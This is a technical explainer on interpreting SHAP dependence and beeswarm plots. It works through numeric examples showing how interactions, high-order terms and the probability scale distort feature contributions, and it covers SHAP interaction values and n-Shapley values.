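The signed average is zero in every case, so it shows neither direction nor size. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* calls averaging the signed values "pointless" for this reason, and *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) calls the resulting zeros "uninteresting". An average clearly different from zero usually means that the plotted rows differ from the comparison data. In the $2x$ model, for example, the signed average would be +2 if the plotted rows had an average $x$ of 6, and −2 if they had an average $x$ of 4.

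**The average absolute value** measures the size of a feature's contributions but not their direction. A model that predicted $-2x$ would have the same average, 2.4, as one that predicts $2x$. *CIMLA* (2023) uses the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared contribution and also loses the sign. For a linear model with independent features, each scaled to a variance of 1, the root mean square equals the absolute value of the coefficient, so it naturally extends the usual measure of importance in linear models.

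Lundberg and colleagues tested the average absolute value on their two fever trees. In the tree that adds 10 points for a cough, cough matters more than fever, and its average is higher, at 25 compared with 20. An older measure called gain, which adds up how much each split in the tree reduces the error, ranks fever above cough. The average absolute value therefore works well for comparing sizes in this example, but different measures of size can still give different results. The condition that 1 percent of patients have averages only 0.2, the same as a feature that contributes +0.2 to half of the rows and −0.2 to the rest. But the condition's root mean square is about 1.0, five times that of the other feature, because squaring gives more weight to rare large contributions.

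Interactions also make it harder to measure the size of a feature's effect. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) considers the model $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$. If the features are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the contribution of $x_1$ is $x_1 + x_1x_2$. The two terms cancel whenever $x_2 = -1$, so the average absolute contribution is only 1, whereas the absolute values of the two terms add up to 2. The paper suggests using that sum instead, or measuring the importance of each main effect and interaction separately.

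The sign of most contributions depends on how the feature's values are distributed. In the rare-condition example, 99 percent of contributions are negative, so a label based on the majority would be "negative", even though having the condition always adds 10 points. If most people had the condition, the label would be "positive". For $x^2$, three of the five contributions are negative, but neither label describes a feature that raises predictions at both extremes.

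The correlation between a feature's values and its contributions is a better guide to direction. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) fits regression models to the preferences of reward models, which score the answers of AI systems according to human preferences. For each feature, it reports the average absolute SHAP value as the magnitude and the correlation as the direction. This works well when the contributions rise or fall in a roughly straight line. For example, the correlation is 1 for $2x$ and −1 for $-2x$.

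For $x^2$ the correlation is 0 because the falling half of the curve offsets the rising half. The feature still affects the prediction, but in no single direction. The correlation also depends on which values of $x$ are in the data. It is 0.96 if the rows include only 0, 1 and 2, and −0.96 if they include only −2, −1 and 0. The correlation can be high even if the effect reverses over part of the range. If $x$ is equally often −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.86, although the prediction falls as $x$ goes from −1 to 0.

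*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a feature can be important to a model and still have no linear direction. The proof uses a model that adds the centred square of one feature to a linear term for another, where the features are independent and the squared one is symmetric around zero. A simple version is $x_1^2 + x_2$, with $x_1$ distributed as in the parabola example and $x_2$ equally often −1 and 1. The average absolute contribution is 1.6 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ is the more important feature. But a linear regression fitted to the model's predictions gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 0 and $x_2$ a coefficient of 1.

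Kim and colleagues propose a table that lists each important feature's average absolute SHAP value next to its coefficient in such a regression. The table also reports the share of the variation in the predictions that the regression reproduces. For $x_1^2 + x_2$, that share is only 1 / 3.8, or 26 percent, so the coefficients miss most of what the model does. The share describes the regression as a whole, and an analyst would still need the dependence plot to find that $x_1$ has a U-shaped effect.

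### Beeswarm plots

A beeswarm plot summarises many features in one picture. Each feature has a horizontal strip of dots, one for each row of data, placed by SHAP value. Dots with similar values pile up, so the strip is thicker where contributions are more common. Colour shows the feature's value, by default from blue for low to red for high. In the plot for the census model, the blue dots for age lie on the left, which means that being young lowers the predicted chance of a high income, according to the SHAP documentation page *beeswarm plot*.

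The plot shows the same two numbers for each dot as a dependence plot, but it shows the feature's value by colour instead of horizontal position. Enouen and Liu argue that colour cannot convey this value precisely enough, especially for curves that rise and fall repeatedly. Even a simple curve loses much of its shape. In the census model, the contribution of age rises steeply between 20 and 40, but a reader cannot find those ages in a gradual change from blue to red.

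For $2x$, the dots in the beeswarm plot change from blue on the left to purple in the middle and red on the right. For $x^2$, the dots at +2 are a mixture of pure blue and pure red, because they come from $x = -2$ and $x = 2$. The interaction in the simulated data also mixes blue and red dots, at both ends of the row. A reader can tell from the mixed colours that the effect is not a steady rise or fall, but may struggle to tell a curve from an interaction. A dependence plot makes the difference easy to see. It can also use colour to show a second feature, whereas a beeswarm plot uses colour to show the value of the feature itself.

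In large datasets, dots also cover one another. *Learning-From-Disagreement* (2022) shows a beeswarm plot in which overlapping dots hide many rows with high feature values and negative contributions. It instead divides the feature values and SHAP values into bins and draws a bubble for each combination, which makes the hidden rows visible. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that the majority of patients can also obscure small but clinically important groups, and that the plot can mask interactions when the contributions are skewed or form two clusters.

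By default, the software sorts features by average absolute contribution, so a feature with large contributions to a few rows, such as capital gains in the census model, can rank below features with moderate contributions to many rows. Sorting by the largest absolute contribution avoids this, but a single unusual row can then determine a feature's position.

Enouen and Liu also criticise the beeswarm plot's colours. Other SHAP plots use red for contributions that raise the prediction and blue for those that lower it, but a beeswarm plot uses red for high feature values and blue for low ones. A red dot to the left of zero is therefore a high value with a negative contribution. Lundberg and colleagues' 2018 paper uses both schemes, colouring contributions by sign in one figure and dots by feature value in another. Enouen and Liu add that a scale with two contrasting ends suits quantities with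 a meaningful midpoint, such as contributions around zero. Most features run from low to high without such a midpoint, so a scale that changes steadily from one shade to another would suit them better.

They recommend looking at the curve for each feature. For readers unwilling to do that, they suggest removing the colour from the beeswarm plot or reporting the variance of the SHAP values instead. They base this on general principles of data visualisation, not on an experiment with readers. Their objection to the red and blue scale is convincing, but without colour the plots for $2x$ and $-2x$ would look identical, and the SHAP values have a variance of 8 in both cases. Changing the colour scale avoids the confusion and still shows the direction of the effect. The software accepts other scales, and the beeswarm plot in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* uses one that runs from purple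 to yellow.

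## How interactions spread the points and split an effect between features

In the plot for the fever tree, the dots for patients with and without a cough are 20 points apart at each fever value because the two symptoms interact. SHAP divides every interaction equally among the features involved, so each feature's plot shows only its share, and the rest appears in the plots of the other features.

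### Main effects and interactions

Functional ANOVA writes a prediction as a sum of terms for single features, pairs, triples and so on:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(x).$$

The constant $f_0$ is the baseline. The main effect $f_i(x_i)$ is the change in the average prediction when only $x_i$ becomes known. The interaction $f_{ij}$ is the average prediction with both $x_i$ and $x_j$ known, minus the baseline and the two main effects. Each term for three or more features is likewise the average prediction with those features known, minus the terms for every smaller subset of them. The sum of all the terms equals the prediction.

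In the fever tree, the baseline is 20. The average prediction for patients with a fever is 40, so the main effect of fever is +20, and the main effect of no fever is −20. Cough has the same main effects. For a patient with both symptoms, the baseline and main effects add up to 20 + 20 + 20 = 60, but the prediction is 80, so the interaction is +20. For a patient with only a fever, they add up to 20 + 20 − 20 = 20, but the prediction is 0, so the interaction is −20. The interaction is also −20 for a patient with only a cough, and it is +20 for a patient with neither symptom.

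The same function can be written as a sum of this kind in many ways. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the terms become unique only once the analyst fixes the data used for averaging. A main effect therefore depends on both the model and the dataset. If coughs were more common among the comparison patients, fever would have a larger main effect in the same tree.

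### Equal shares

The SHAP value of a feature is its main effect plus half of each two-way interaction that involves it, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on:

$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots + \frac{1}{d} f_{1\dots d}.$$

Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, derive this split from the Shapley formula. The weights make sense if we think of revealing the features in random order. The interaction of fever and cough affects the average prediction only once both symptoms are known, so whichever symptom is revealed last receives it. Each symptom comes last in half of the orders, so each receives half of the interaction. When three features interact, each comes last in a third of the orders and receives a third of the interaction.

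The algebra for three features gives the same result. Feature 1 comes first in a third of the orders, and the average prediction then changes by $f_1$. In a sixth of the orders it comes just after feature 2 and adds $f_1 + f_{12}$, and in another sixth it comes just after feature 3 and adds $f_1 + f_{13}$. In the remaining third it comes last and adds $f_1 + f_{12} + f_{13} + f_{123}$. The weighted sum is

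$$\phi_1 = f_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f_{12} + f_{13}) + \tfrac{1}{3}f_{123}.$$

For the patient with both symptoms, fever receives its main effect of +20 and half of the +20 interaction, which gives +30. For the patient with only a fever, fever receives the same main effect and half of the −20 interaction, which gives +10.

The formula is older than SHAP. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) traces it to the "dividends" that John Harsanyi defined for cooperative games in 1963, and Bordt and von Luxburg note that several groups have rediscovered it since. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) applies it to categorical features like the two symptoms. Equal division always holds for terms calculated from $v$, the average prediction when some features are known, but Herren and colleagues point out that these terms are functional ANOVA effects only if the averaging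 treats the features as independent.

The formula also explains the vertical spread in a dependence plot. All rows with the same $x_i$ have the same main effect $f_i(x_i)$, so any difference between their dots comes from the other terms.

### A plot that rises while the prediction falls

Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, are each −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability, and the model predicts $2a + 3ab$. The baseline is 0. The main effect of $a$ is $2a$, because $3ab$ averages to zero when only $a$ is known. The main effect of $b$ is zero, and the interaction is $3ab$. SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two features, so $a$ contributes $2a + 1.5ab$ and $b$ contributes $1.5ab$.

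| $a$ | $b$ | Prediction | Main effect of $a$ | Interaction | Contribution of $a$ | Contribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | +2 | +3 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −5 | −2 | −3 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | −3 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | +3 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

In the rows with $b = -1$, raising $a$ from −1 to 1 lowers the prediction from 1 to −1. In the dependence plot for $a$, however, the dots for these rows rise from −0.5 to +0.5. A reader who coloured the dots by $b$ would see two rising lines, one steep and one shallow, and would wrongly conclude that a higher $a$ also raises the prediction, by a smaller amount, in the half of the rows where $b = -1$.

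The dots rise because a SHAP value mixes the effect of $a$ in this row with its average effect over all rows. When $a$ comes first in the order, $b$ is still unknown, and moving from $a = -1$ to $a = 1$ raises the average prediction by 4. When $a$ comes after $b = -1$, the same step lowers the prediction by 2. The plotted rise is the mean of +4 and −2, which is +1. For $b = 1$, it is the mean of +4 and +10, which is +7. If the model has no interactions of more than two features, the rise in each group is halfway between the average effect and the group's own effect. In the fever tree, the dots for patients without a cough rise by 20, halfway between the average effect of 40 and their own effect of 0.

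Colouring by a second feature still helps to find interactions. In this example, the colours show that $a$ and $b$ interact and that $a$ has a larger effect when $b = 1$. But the slope of a coloured band is not the effect of $a$ in that group, and it can even have the wrong sign.

Whether this happens depends on the size of the interaction. If the model is $2a + cab$, raising $a$ in the group with $b = -1$ changes the prediction by $4 - 2c$ and the plotted contribution by $4 - c$. For $c$ below 2, both increase. For $c$ between 2 and 4, the prediction falls while the plotted contribution rises. For $c$ above 4, both fall, although the plotted contribution falls less. The plot therefore shows the wrong direction when an interaction is strong enough to reverse a feature's effect in one group but not to outweigh the average effect in the plot.

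At $c = 4$, the main effect of $a$ and its half of the interaction cancel in both rows with $b = -1$, so the contribution of $a$ is zero. However, raising $a$ with $b$ fixed at $-1$ lowers the prediction by 4.

Small groups are affected the most. Suppose that $b = 1$ in 90 percent of the rows instead of half, and the model is still $2a + 3ab$. The average of $b$ is now 0.8, so raising $a$ from −1 to 1 increases the average prediction by 8.8. In the minority group, where $b = -1$, the same change in $a$ still lowers the prediction by 2. That group's dots now rise by 3.4, the mean of 8.8 and −2. The model's predictions for these rows have not changed, but their dots have moved further towards the pattern of the majority.

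### Equal contributions with different causes

A single SHAP value cannot show whether it comes from a main effect or an interaction, as Bordt and von Luxburg point out. In the row with $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, the model $2a + 3ab$ predicts −1, with contributions of +0.5 from $a$ and −1.5 from $b$. The additive model $0.5a + 1.5b$ gives the same prediction and contributions for this row. But lowering $a$ to −1 changes the prediction from −1 to 1 in the model with the interaction and from −1 to −2 in the additive model.

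*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares two effects for each feature in each row. The standalone effect is the average change in the prediction when the row's value for the feature replaces the values in the comparison rows. The in-context effect is the average change when the feature goes from a comparison value to the row's own value and the row's other features stay fixed. For $a$ in the row with $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, the standalone effect is +2 and the in-context effect is −1. Oh labels a feature "reversed" when the two effects have opposite signs. In the row with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the effects are +2 and +5, and $a$ is labeled "amplified". The SHAP value of $a$ is the mean of the two effects in each row, +0.5 in the first and +3.5 in the second.

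To find out how often features with similar SHAP values behave differently, Oh trained random forests on data about medical insurance charges, wine quality, house prices and bike rentals. He looked for pairs of contributions from the same dataset that had the same sign and differed by at most 10 percent. In 45 to 57 percent of these pairs, the two features had different labels. The share depends on the analyst's threshold for how large an effect must be to count. Oh excluded features without a relevant effect and labels that changed too often when he resampled the comparison data, which left 812 of 3,360 cases. Even so, the result suggests that a model's interactions often matter when interpreting a contribution.

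In one of his examples, a model of insurance charges, smoking has a large standalone effect and an interaction effect that changes sign at a body-mass index of 30. In a dependence plot for smoking, smokers would lie above the main effect on one side of that threshold and below it on the other. A reader would need to colour the dots by body-mass index to see why.

### An important feature with no main effect

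If the model predicts $3ab$ instead of $2a + 3ab$, neither feature has a main effect. The contribution of $a$ is $1.5ab$, so at both $a = 1$ and $a = -1$ it is +1.5 or −1.5, depending on $b$. The average contribution is zero at both values of $a$, and the partial dependence of $a$ is flat.

Yet $a$ matters in every row, because changing its sign switches the prediction between 3 and −3. A smooth curve through the dots would hide this effect, as it does for the X-shaped cloud in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues. The individual dots and the average absolute SHAP value of 1.5 both show it.

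The main effect is exactly zero only because $b$ is balanced. If $b$ were 1 in 60 percent of the rows, its average would be 0.2, and $a$ would have a small main effect of $0.6a$. Effects in real models rarely cancel exactly, but they can come close. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* decomposes an XGBoost model of bike rentals and finds that whether a day is a working day has no visible main effect but interacts strongly with the hour of the day. On working days, the model predicts more rentals in the morning and fewer at night and around noon. These differences cancel when averaged over the day. A planner who relied on partial dependence would conclude that the working-day feature does not matter, although the model needs it to predict the morning rush.

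### Halved slopes in a simulation

In a neural network, an effect can also be split in this way, although the network has no explicit interaction term. Herbinger and colleagues simulated three independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an outcome of

$$Y = \begin{cases} 3X_1 + X_3 & \text{if } X_3 > 0 \\ -3X_1 + X_3 & \text{if } X_3 \le 0 \end{cases}$$

plus noise. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on 500 rows. On new data it explained 94 percent of the variation in the outcome, so it had learned the function well.

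The partial dependence curve for $X_1$ was nearly horizontal. Herbinger and colleagues then used an algorithm that splits the data into regions where a feature's effect varies as little as possible. It made the split at $X_3 \approx 0$, the correct place. Within the two regions, the partial dependence curves had slopes close to 3 and −3, the true effects. In the SHAP dependence plot, the slopes for the same two groups were half as steep.

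This result follows from the formula. $X_1$, like $x_2$ in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, has no main effect over the whole dataset, so its plot shows only half of its interaction with $X_3$.

Unlike the plot for $2a + 3ab$, this plot shows the right direction in both groups. The average effect is zero, so moving a slope halfway towards the average halves it but cannot change its sign. A reader could therefore trust the signs in this plot but not the sizes. In practice, the reader has to know the average effect to tell whether the signs are reliable. SHAP interaction values and separate plots for each region can recover the missing half of the interaction effect.

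### Why high-order interactions look small

The more features an interaction involves, the smaller each feature's share. The following models multiply 3 by one, two, three or four independent features, each −1 or +1 with equal probability. In every model, changing the sign of $a$ changes the prediction by 6.

| Model | Change in prediction when $a$ changes sign | Contribution of $a$ | Distance between its dots |
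|---|---|---|---|
| $3a$ | 6 | +3 or −3 | 6 |
| $3ab$ | 6 | +1.5 or −1.5 | 3 |
| $3abc$ | 6 | +1 or −1 | 2 |
| $3abcd$ | 6 | +0.75 or −0.75 | 1.5 |

The contributions of all features still add up to the full interaction, but each feature's SHAP plot shows only part of it. An ICE plot shows the interaction at full size. Herbinger and colleagues note that interactions of every order have the same weight as main effects in an ICE curve, so high-order interactions cause more spread in ICE plots than in SHAP plots.

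Colour also helps less with a three-way interaction. For $3ab$, colouring the dots by $b$ perfectly separates the contributions of +1.5 and −1.5 at each value of $a$. For $3abc$, the contribution of $a$ depends on the product $bc$. Among rows with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, half have a contribution of +1 and half have −1, and the same is true when $b = -1$. Colouring by $b$ or by $c$ therefore gives a random mixture of colours, and the reader may mistake the exact dependence on $bc$ for noise.

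Herbinger and colleagues tested how easily an algorithm can miss such interactions. They simulated data in which the slope of $X_1$ takes one of five values between −5 and 4. The sign of $X_3$ determines whether the slope is positive or negative, and three other features determine its exact value. They trained an XGBoost model and ran their algorithm 30 times to divide the data into regions. With SHAP values calculated once for the whole dataset, the algorithm split on $X_3$ every time but split the data further in only 10 percent of runs, compared with 90 percent when it used ICE curves.

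Recalculating the SHAP values within each region raised the figure to 87 percent. Within a region where $X_3 \le 0$, the sign of $X_3$ no longer varies, so an interaction of $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_4$ becomes an interaction of $X_1$ and $X_4$, and its weight rises from a third to a half. The original SHAP values may still have contained traces of the smaller interactions despite the 10 percent figure, because the algorithm stopped when a new split would have brought less than a tenth of the previous split's improvement. A reader who scans a plot for its most obvious pattern may also miss these smaller interactions.

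Bordt and von Luxburg give an extreme example, a checkerboard function that predicts 0 on black squares and 1 on white ones. In seven dimensions, the colour of a square depends on all seven features, and knowing only six of them doesn't help predict it. If the colours are balanced, the baseline is 0.5, and each feature contributes +0.07 or −0.07, a seventh of the distance from the baseline to the prediction. But moving any one feature into the next square changes the prediction by 1.

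High-order interactions like the one in this function are also hard to estimate. With too few comparison rows, the calculation produced main effects and small interactions that the function does not have. For a three-dimensional checkerboard, these errors disappeared with more rows. For the seven-dimensional one, Bordt and von Luxburg used up to a million rows and could reliably detect the interaction but not measure it precisely. Some of the spread in a plot can therefore be estimation error if the software uses few comparison rows.

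Two-way interactions are much easier to divide between features. The SHAP package's sampling method starts with the subsets that contain a single feature or all features but one. Herren and colleagues show that these subsets, two for each feature, are enough to divide main effects and two-way interactions correctly. With six features, that means 12 subsets instead of 64. If the model has interactions among three or more features, the method may need many more subsets.

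Models differ greatly in how much interaction they contain. Bordt and von Luxburg measure this as the average number of features in a term, weighted by the term's absolute size. An additive model scores 1, and the model $2a + 3ab$ scores (2 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 5 = 1.6. When they compared several kinds of models on four small datasets, additive models were often nearly as accurate as the best alternative, although a model with some interactions usually did slightly better on the more complex datasets. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar rows in its training data, contained very high-order interactions but tended to be less accurate than the additive model. A wide vertical spread may therefore reflect only how that type of model combines its inputs, and is not evidence that the model has captured something real about the world.

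### Interactions created by the probability scale

The spread in a plot also depends on the units of the prediction. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.02 only to about 0.05. Even in a logistic regression without interaction terms, the effect of one feature on the probability therefore depends on all the others, which is by definition an interaction. In such a model, each feature's dots fall on a single line when the SHAP values are in log-odds but spread vertically when they are in probability.

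Suppose a model has two independent features, $x$ and $z$, which are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The log-odds are −3.89 when both are 0. Setting $x$ to 1 adds 1 to the log-odds, and setting $z$ to 1 adds 3.89.

| $x$ | $z$ | Probability | Contribution of $x$ in log-odds | Contribution of $x$ in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.5 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | +0.5 | +0.04 |
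| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | +0.5 | +0.09 |

The plot for $x$ has one height at each value of $x$ in log-odds but two in probability, where colouring the dots by $z$ would show a clear interaction. The rise in each group's dots again falls between that group's own effect and the average effect. When $z = 0$, going from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ raises the probability by 3 percentage points, but the dots rise by 8. When $z = 1$, the probability rises by 23 points and the dots by 18.

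Survival models behave the same way. A standard Cox model without interaction terms is additive in the logarithm of the hazard, the rate at which deaths occur at a given moment. Langbein and colleagues prove that interactions appear when such a model is explained in terms of the hazard or the probability of survival, even if the features are independent. This happens because adding logarithms of hazards multiplies the hazards themselves. Suppose two risk factors each double the hazard, and the hazard is 1 with neither factor. It is then 2 with one factor and 4 with both, so a factor adds 1 when the other is absent and 2 when it is present.

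Lundberg and colleagues plotted contributions to the logarithm of the death rate, so conversion to another scale cannot explain the interaction between blood pressure and age in their mortality model. It also cannot explain the spread in the census plot for age, which is in log-odds. In both cases, the model combined the features non-additively on the same scale on which it sums the outputs of its trees.

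Changing the scale can also produce an interaction in log-odds where there is none in probability. Suppose a model predicts a probability of 0.1 for people with neither of two risk factors, 0.2 for people with either one, and 0.3 for people with both. Each factor adds 0.1, so the two don't interact in probability. In log-odds, however, whichever factor is added first contributes 0.81 and the other contributes 0.54. Whether two features interact therefore depends on the scale the analyst chooses. Log-odds are the natural choice for studying how a logistic regression or boosted tree model combines its features. Probabilities are more useful when a decision depends on the size of the risk, since a patient gains more from avoiding 23 percentage points of risk than from avoiding 3.

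The direction of the coloured bands can sometimes show that a model has an interaction in log-odds. If a model is additive in log-odds, a change in one feature that raises the log-odds in one row raises them, and therefore the probability, in every row. Converting to probabilities can make some bands steeper than others, but they must all rise or fall together. So if marginal SHAP values in probability rise for one group and fall for another over the same range of a feature, the model must have an interaction in log-odds. If the bands rise or fall together, the model may still have one, and the analyst has to repeat the plot in log-odds to find out.

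## Ways to separate interactions from a feature's own effect

A SHAP value combines a feature's main effect with its share of any interactions, and the dependence plot does not show how much comes from each. The quickest way to separate the two only requires recolouring the dots. Other methods calculate extra values for every row, divide the data into regions, or fit further models to the predictions.

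### Colouring by a second feature

Colouring the points by a second feature requires only the SHAP values and the data, but someone has to choose that feature. With 30 features, each plot has 29 candidates, so software ranks them using a rule of thumb.

shapviz's *Interaction Strength*, a help page for an R package that draws SHAP plots, describes one such rule. To rank the candidates for a plot of age, the package sorts the rows into bins of similar age. Within each bin, it fits a straight line that predicts the SHAP value of age from the candidate feature, and records the share of the variation that the line explains ($R^2$). A candidate's score is its average $R^2$ over the bins, and the feature with the highest score provides the colour. Rows in the same bin have nearly the same age, so most of the variation in their SHAP values should come from other features. The default number of bins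 for $n$ rows is the smaller of $n/20$ and $\sqrt{n}$, rounded up, according to shapviz's *potential_interactions*. With 1,000 rows, this gives 32 bins of about 31 rows each.

The rule works perfectly for the model $2a + 3ab$, because $b$ explains all of the variation at each value of $a$ and so scores 1.

For the three-way interaction $3abc$, the software's automatic choice of colouring feature fails because it scores one candidate at a time. Only the product $bc$ matters, so $b$ and $c$ each have a true score of 0. In a bin of 31 rows, even an irrelevant feature has an $R^2$ of about 0.03 by chance, so the software may well choose a feature that the model never uses. An analyst who suspects a three-way interaction can add a column for $b$ times $c$ and colour by that, which separates the dots completely but requires guessing the right combination.

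Fitting a straight line can also make the software choose a feature that is merely correlated with the one that interacts. Suppose $b$ is equally often −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the model predicts $3a$ when $b$ is −2 or 2 and $-3a$ when it is −1 or 1. The sign of $a$'s effect depends entirely on $b$, but the sign is the same at both extremes of $b$, so the best line is flat and $b$ scores 0. Now add a feature $c$ that the model ignores. It is 1 in 90 percent of the rows where $b$ is −2 or 2 and in 10 percent of the others. Its score is 0.64, so the software colours the plot by $c$. The reader sees two fairly distinct bands and wrongly concludes that $a$ interacts with $c$.

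A feature that rises with age, such as years of work experience, can rank first even when the model has no interactions. Age and its SHAP value still vary a little within each bin, and the feature explains part of that variation. Some feature always ranks first, so a reader should first check that the plot shows vertical spread among points at the same age.

Two of the package's settings reduce such errors. By default, a bin where the SHAP values differ by 0.01 counts as much as one where they differ by 2, but the user can give more weight to bins with more spread. The package also converts categories, such as type of employer, to numbers whose order may be arbitrary, but the user can turn this off.

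The Python package SHAP also ranks candidates by binning, and its documentation refers users to XGBoost for true interaction values. The census tutorial plots age three times, coloured by each of the top three candidates in turn. This is an easy way to guard against a poor first choice, but it does not help when two features matter only in combination. shapiq, a Python package for calculating interactions, draws the dots in one neutral colour unless the user names a feature to colour by.

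### SHAP interaction values

SHAP interaction values divide each SHAP value into a main effect and a separate part for every other feature. Lundberg and colleagues introduced them in the same paper as the dependence plot, adapting an index from game theory. For features $i$ and $j$, the calculation asks how much the effect of revealing $i$ changes once $j$ is known:

$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = \bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

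The interaction value is half the weighted average of this difference over all subsets $S$ that contain neither feature:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\nabla_{ij}(S).$$

The results for one row of data form a square table with a row and a column for each feature. Every pair appears in two cells, $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$, and each cell holds half of the interaction. The diagonal holds what remains of the SHAP value, which Lundberg and colleagues call the main effect:

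$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}.$$

For the patient with fever and cough, revealing the fever raises the average score by 40 if the cough is known and by 20 if it is not. The difference of 20 is split equally between the two interaction cells, so each is +10. Subtracting +10 from fever's SHAP value of +30 leaves a main effect of +20. Cough has the same values, and the four cells add up to the patient's total of 60.

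In the model $2a + 3ab$, the interaction value is $1.5ab$ in each of the two cells, and the main effect of $a$ is $2a$. The dependence plot for $a$ misleads readers about the rows with $b = -1$ because it includes only one of the two cells. Doubling the interaction value restores the missing half, since $2a + 2 \times 1.5ab = 2a + 3ab$. The table shows what happens in each group when $a$ goes from −1 to 1:

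| Group | Change in SHAP value | Change in main effect | Change in main effect plus twice the interaction value | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 1$ | +7 | +4 | +10 | +10 |
| $b = -1$ | +1 | +4 | −2 | −2 |

This works in any model without interactions of three or more features, as long as the analyst doubles the interaction values for all of the feature's partners. But the resulting contributions no longer add up to the prediction's difference from the baseline, because each feature's contribution includes the whole interaction. In the row with $a = b = 1$, they are +5 for $a$ and +3 for $b$, a total of 8, although the prediction is 5 above the baseline.

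Plots differ in whether they double the interaction values. shapviz's *SHAP Dependence Plot* describes an option for plotting only main effects or only interactions, with the interactions already doubled. The grid of beeswarm plots in shapviz's *sv_interaction* also doubles them. Lundberg and colleagues' plots show the values without doubling.

### The blood pressure plot after the split

Lundberg and colleagues applied this method to the blood pressure plot from their mortality model. They plotted the main effects and the interaction values with age separately, each against blood pressure. The main effects had very little vertical spread, and the two plots together nearly reproduced the original, so the interaction with age accounted for most of the original plot's vertical spread.

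The model had 14 features, so blood pressure could interact with 13 others. The colours in the original plot had suggested an interaction with age, and the interaction values show that the other 12 features add little. They also measure the interaction on the model's own scale, which colours cannot do. The plot shows only one of the two equal interaction values for age and blood pressure, so age changes the effect of blood pressure by twice the difference shown on the vertical axis.

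Lundberg and colleagues describe the main effects as what remains after removing all interactions. That is true for interactions between two features, but interactions among three or more leave a remainder. For $3abc$, the SHAP value of $a$ is $abc$, and its interaction values with $b$ and $c$ are $0.75abc$ each. The calculated main effect is therefore $abc - 1.5abc = -0.5abc$, although $a$ has no true main effect. A plot of the calculated effect would have dots at both −0.5 and +0.5 for each value of $a$.

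For $3abcd$, the remainder is $-0.75abcd$, the original SHAP value with the opposite sign, so the split does not reduce the spread. If a main-effect plot made from exact marginal SHAP values still has vertical spread, the model must contain interactions of three or more features. The trees in the mortality model had a depth of 3, so three-way interactions may explain the little spread that remained.

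Interaction values also take longer to compute. For tree models, the method runs Tree SHAP twice for each feature, once treating that feature as known and once as unknown. At Lundberg and colleagues' speed of 0.08 seconds per run, a model with 100 features would need about 16 seconds per row, or more than four hours for 1,000 rows. That model also has 4,950 feature pairs, so an analyst needs to rank them, for example by average absolute interaction value, before plotting any.

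### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg extend this approach to interactions of any size with n-Shapley values, which assign a number to every group of up to $n$ features. With $n = 1$, these are the ordinary SHAP values. With $n = 2$, they are SHAP interaction values, except that each pair has one number instead of two equal halves. When $n$ equals the number of features, they are the full set of main effects and interactions.

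Bordt and von Luxburg build up the values one order at a time. Let $I(S)$ be the Shapley interaction index of a group $S$, which for a pair is $2\Phi_{ij}$. A group of exactly $n$ features receives $I(S)$. A smaller group keeps its value from the previous order, plus a correction for the groups $T$ of $n$ features that contain it:

$$\Phi^{(n)}(S) = \Phi^{(n-1)}(S) + B_{n-|S|} \sum_{T \supset S,\; |T| = n} I(T).$$

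The numbers $B_1 = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, $B_2 = \tfrac{1}{6}$ and so on are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence in mathematics. They correct the smaller groups each time larger ones enter, so that the total remains the prediction minus the baseline. For the model $3abc$, the steps are:

| $n$ | Each single feature | Each pair | All three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $abc$ | | |
| 2 | $-0.5abc$ | $1.5abc$ | |
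| 3 | 0 | 0 | $3abc$ |

Each row adds up to $3abc$, but only the last matches the model. The values for $n = 2$ are more detailed than ordinary SHAP values, but they include main effects and two-way interactions that the model does not have. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the values recover the model's terms exactly if $n$ is at least the number of features in the model's largest interaction. For marginal SHAP values, this holds even when the features are correlated.

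One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses ten features from US census data to predict whether a person has a high income. In the ordinary dependence plot for age, the dots scatter around a curve. They move closer to a single curve as $n$, the largest number of features an interaction term can include, rises from 1 to 2, 4 and 10. The scatter has to vanish at $n = 10$, because every interaction then has its own term and the term for age depends only on age. But the gradual change shows that the classifier has interactions among more than two features, since a model with only two-way interactions would have lost all its scatter at $n = 2$.

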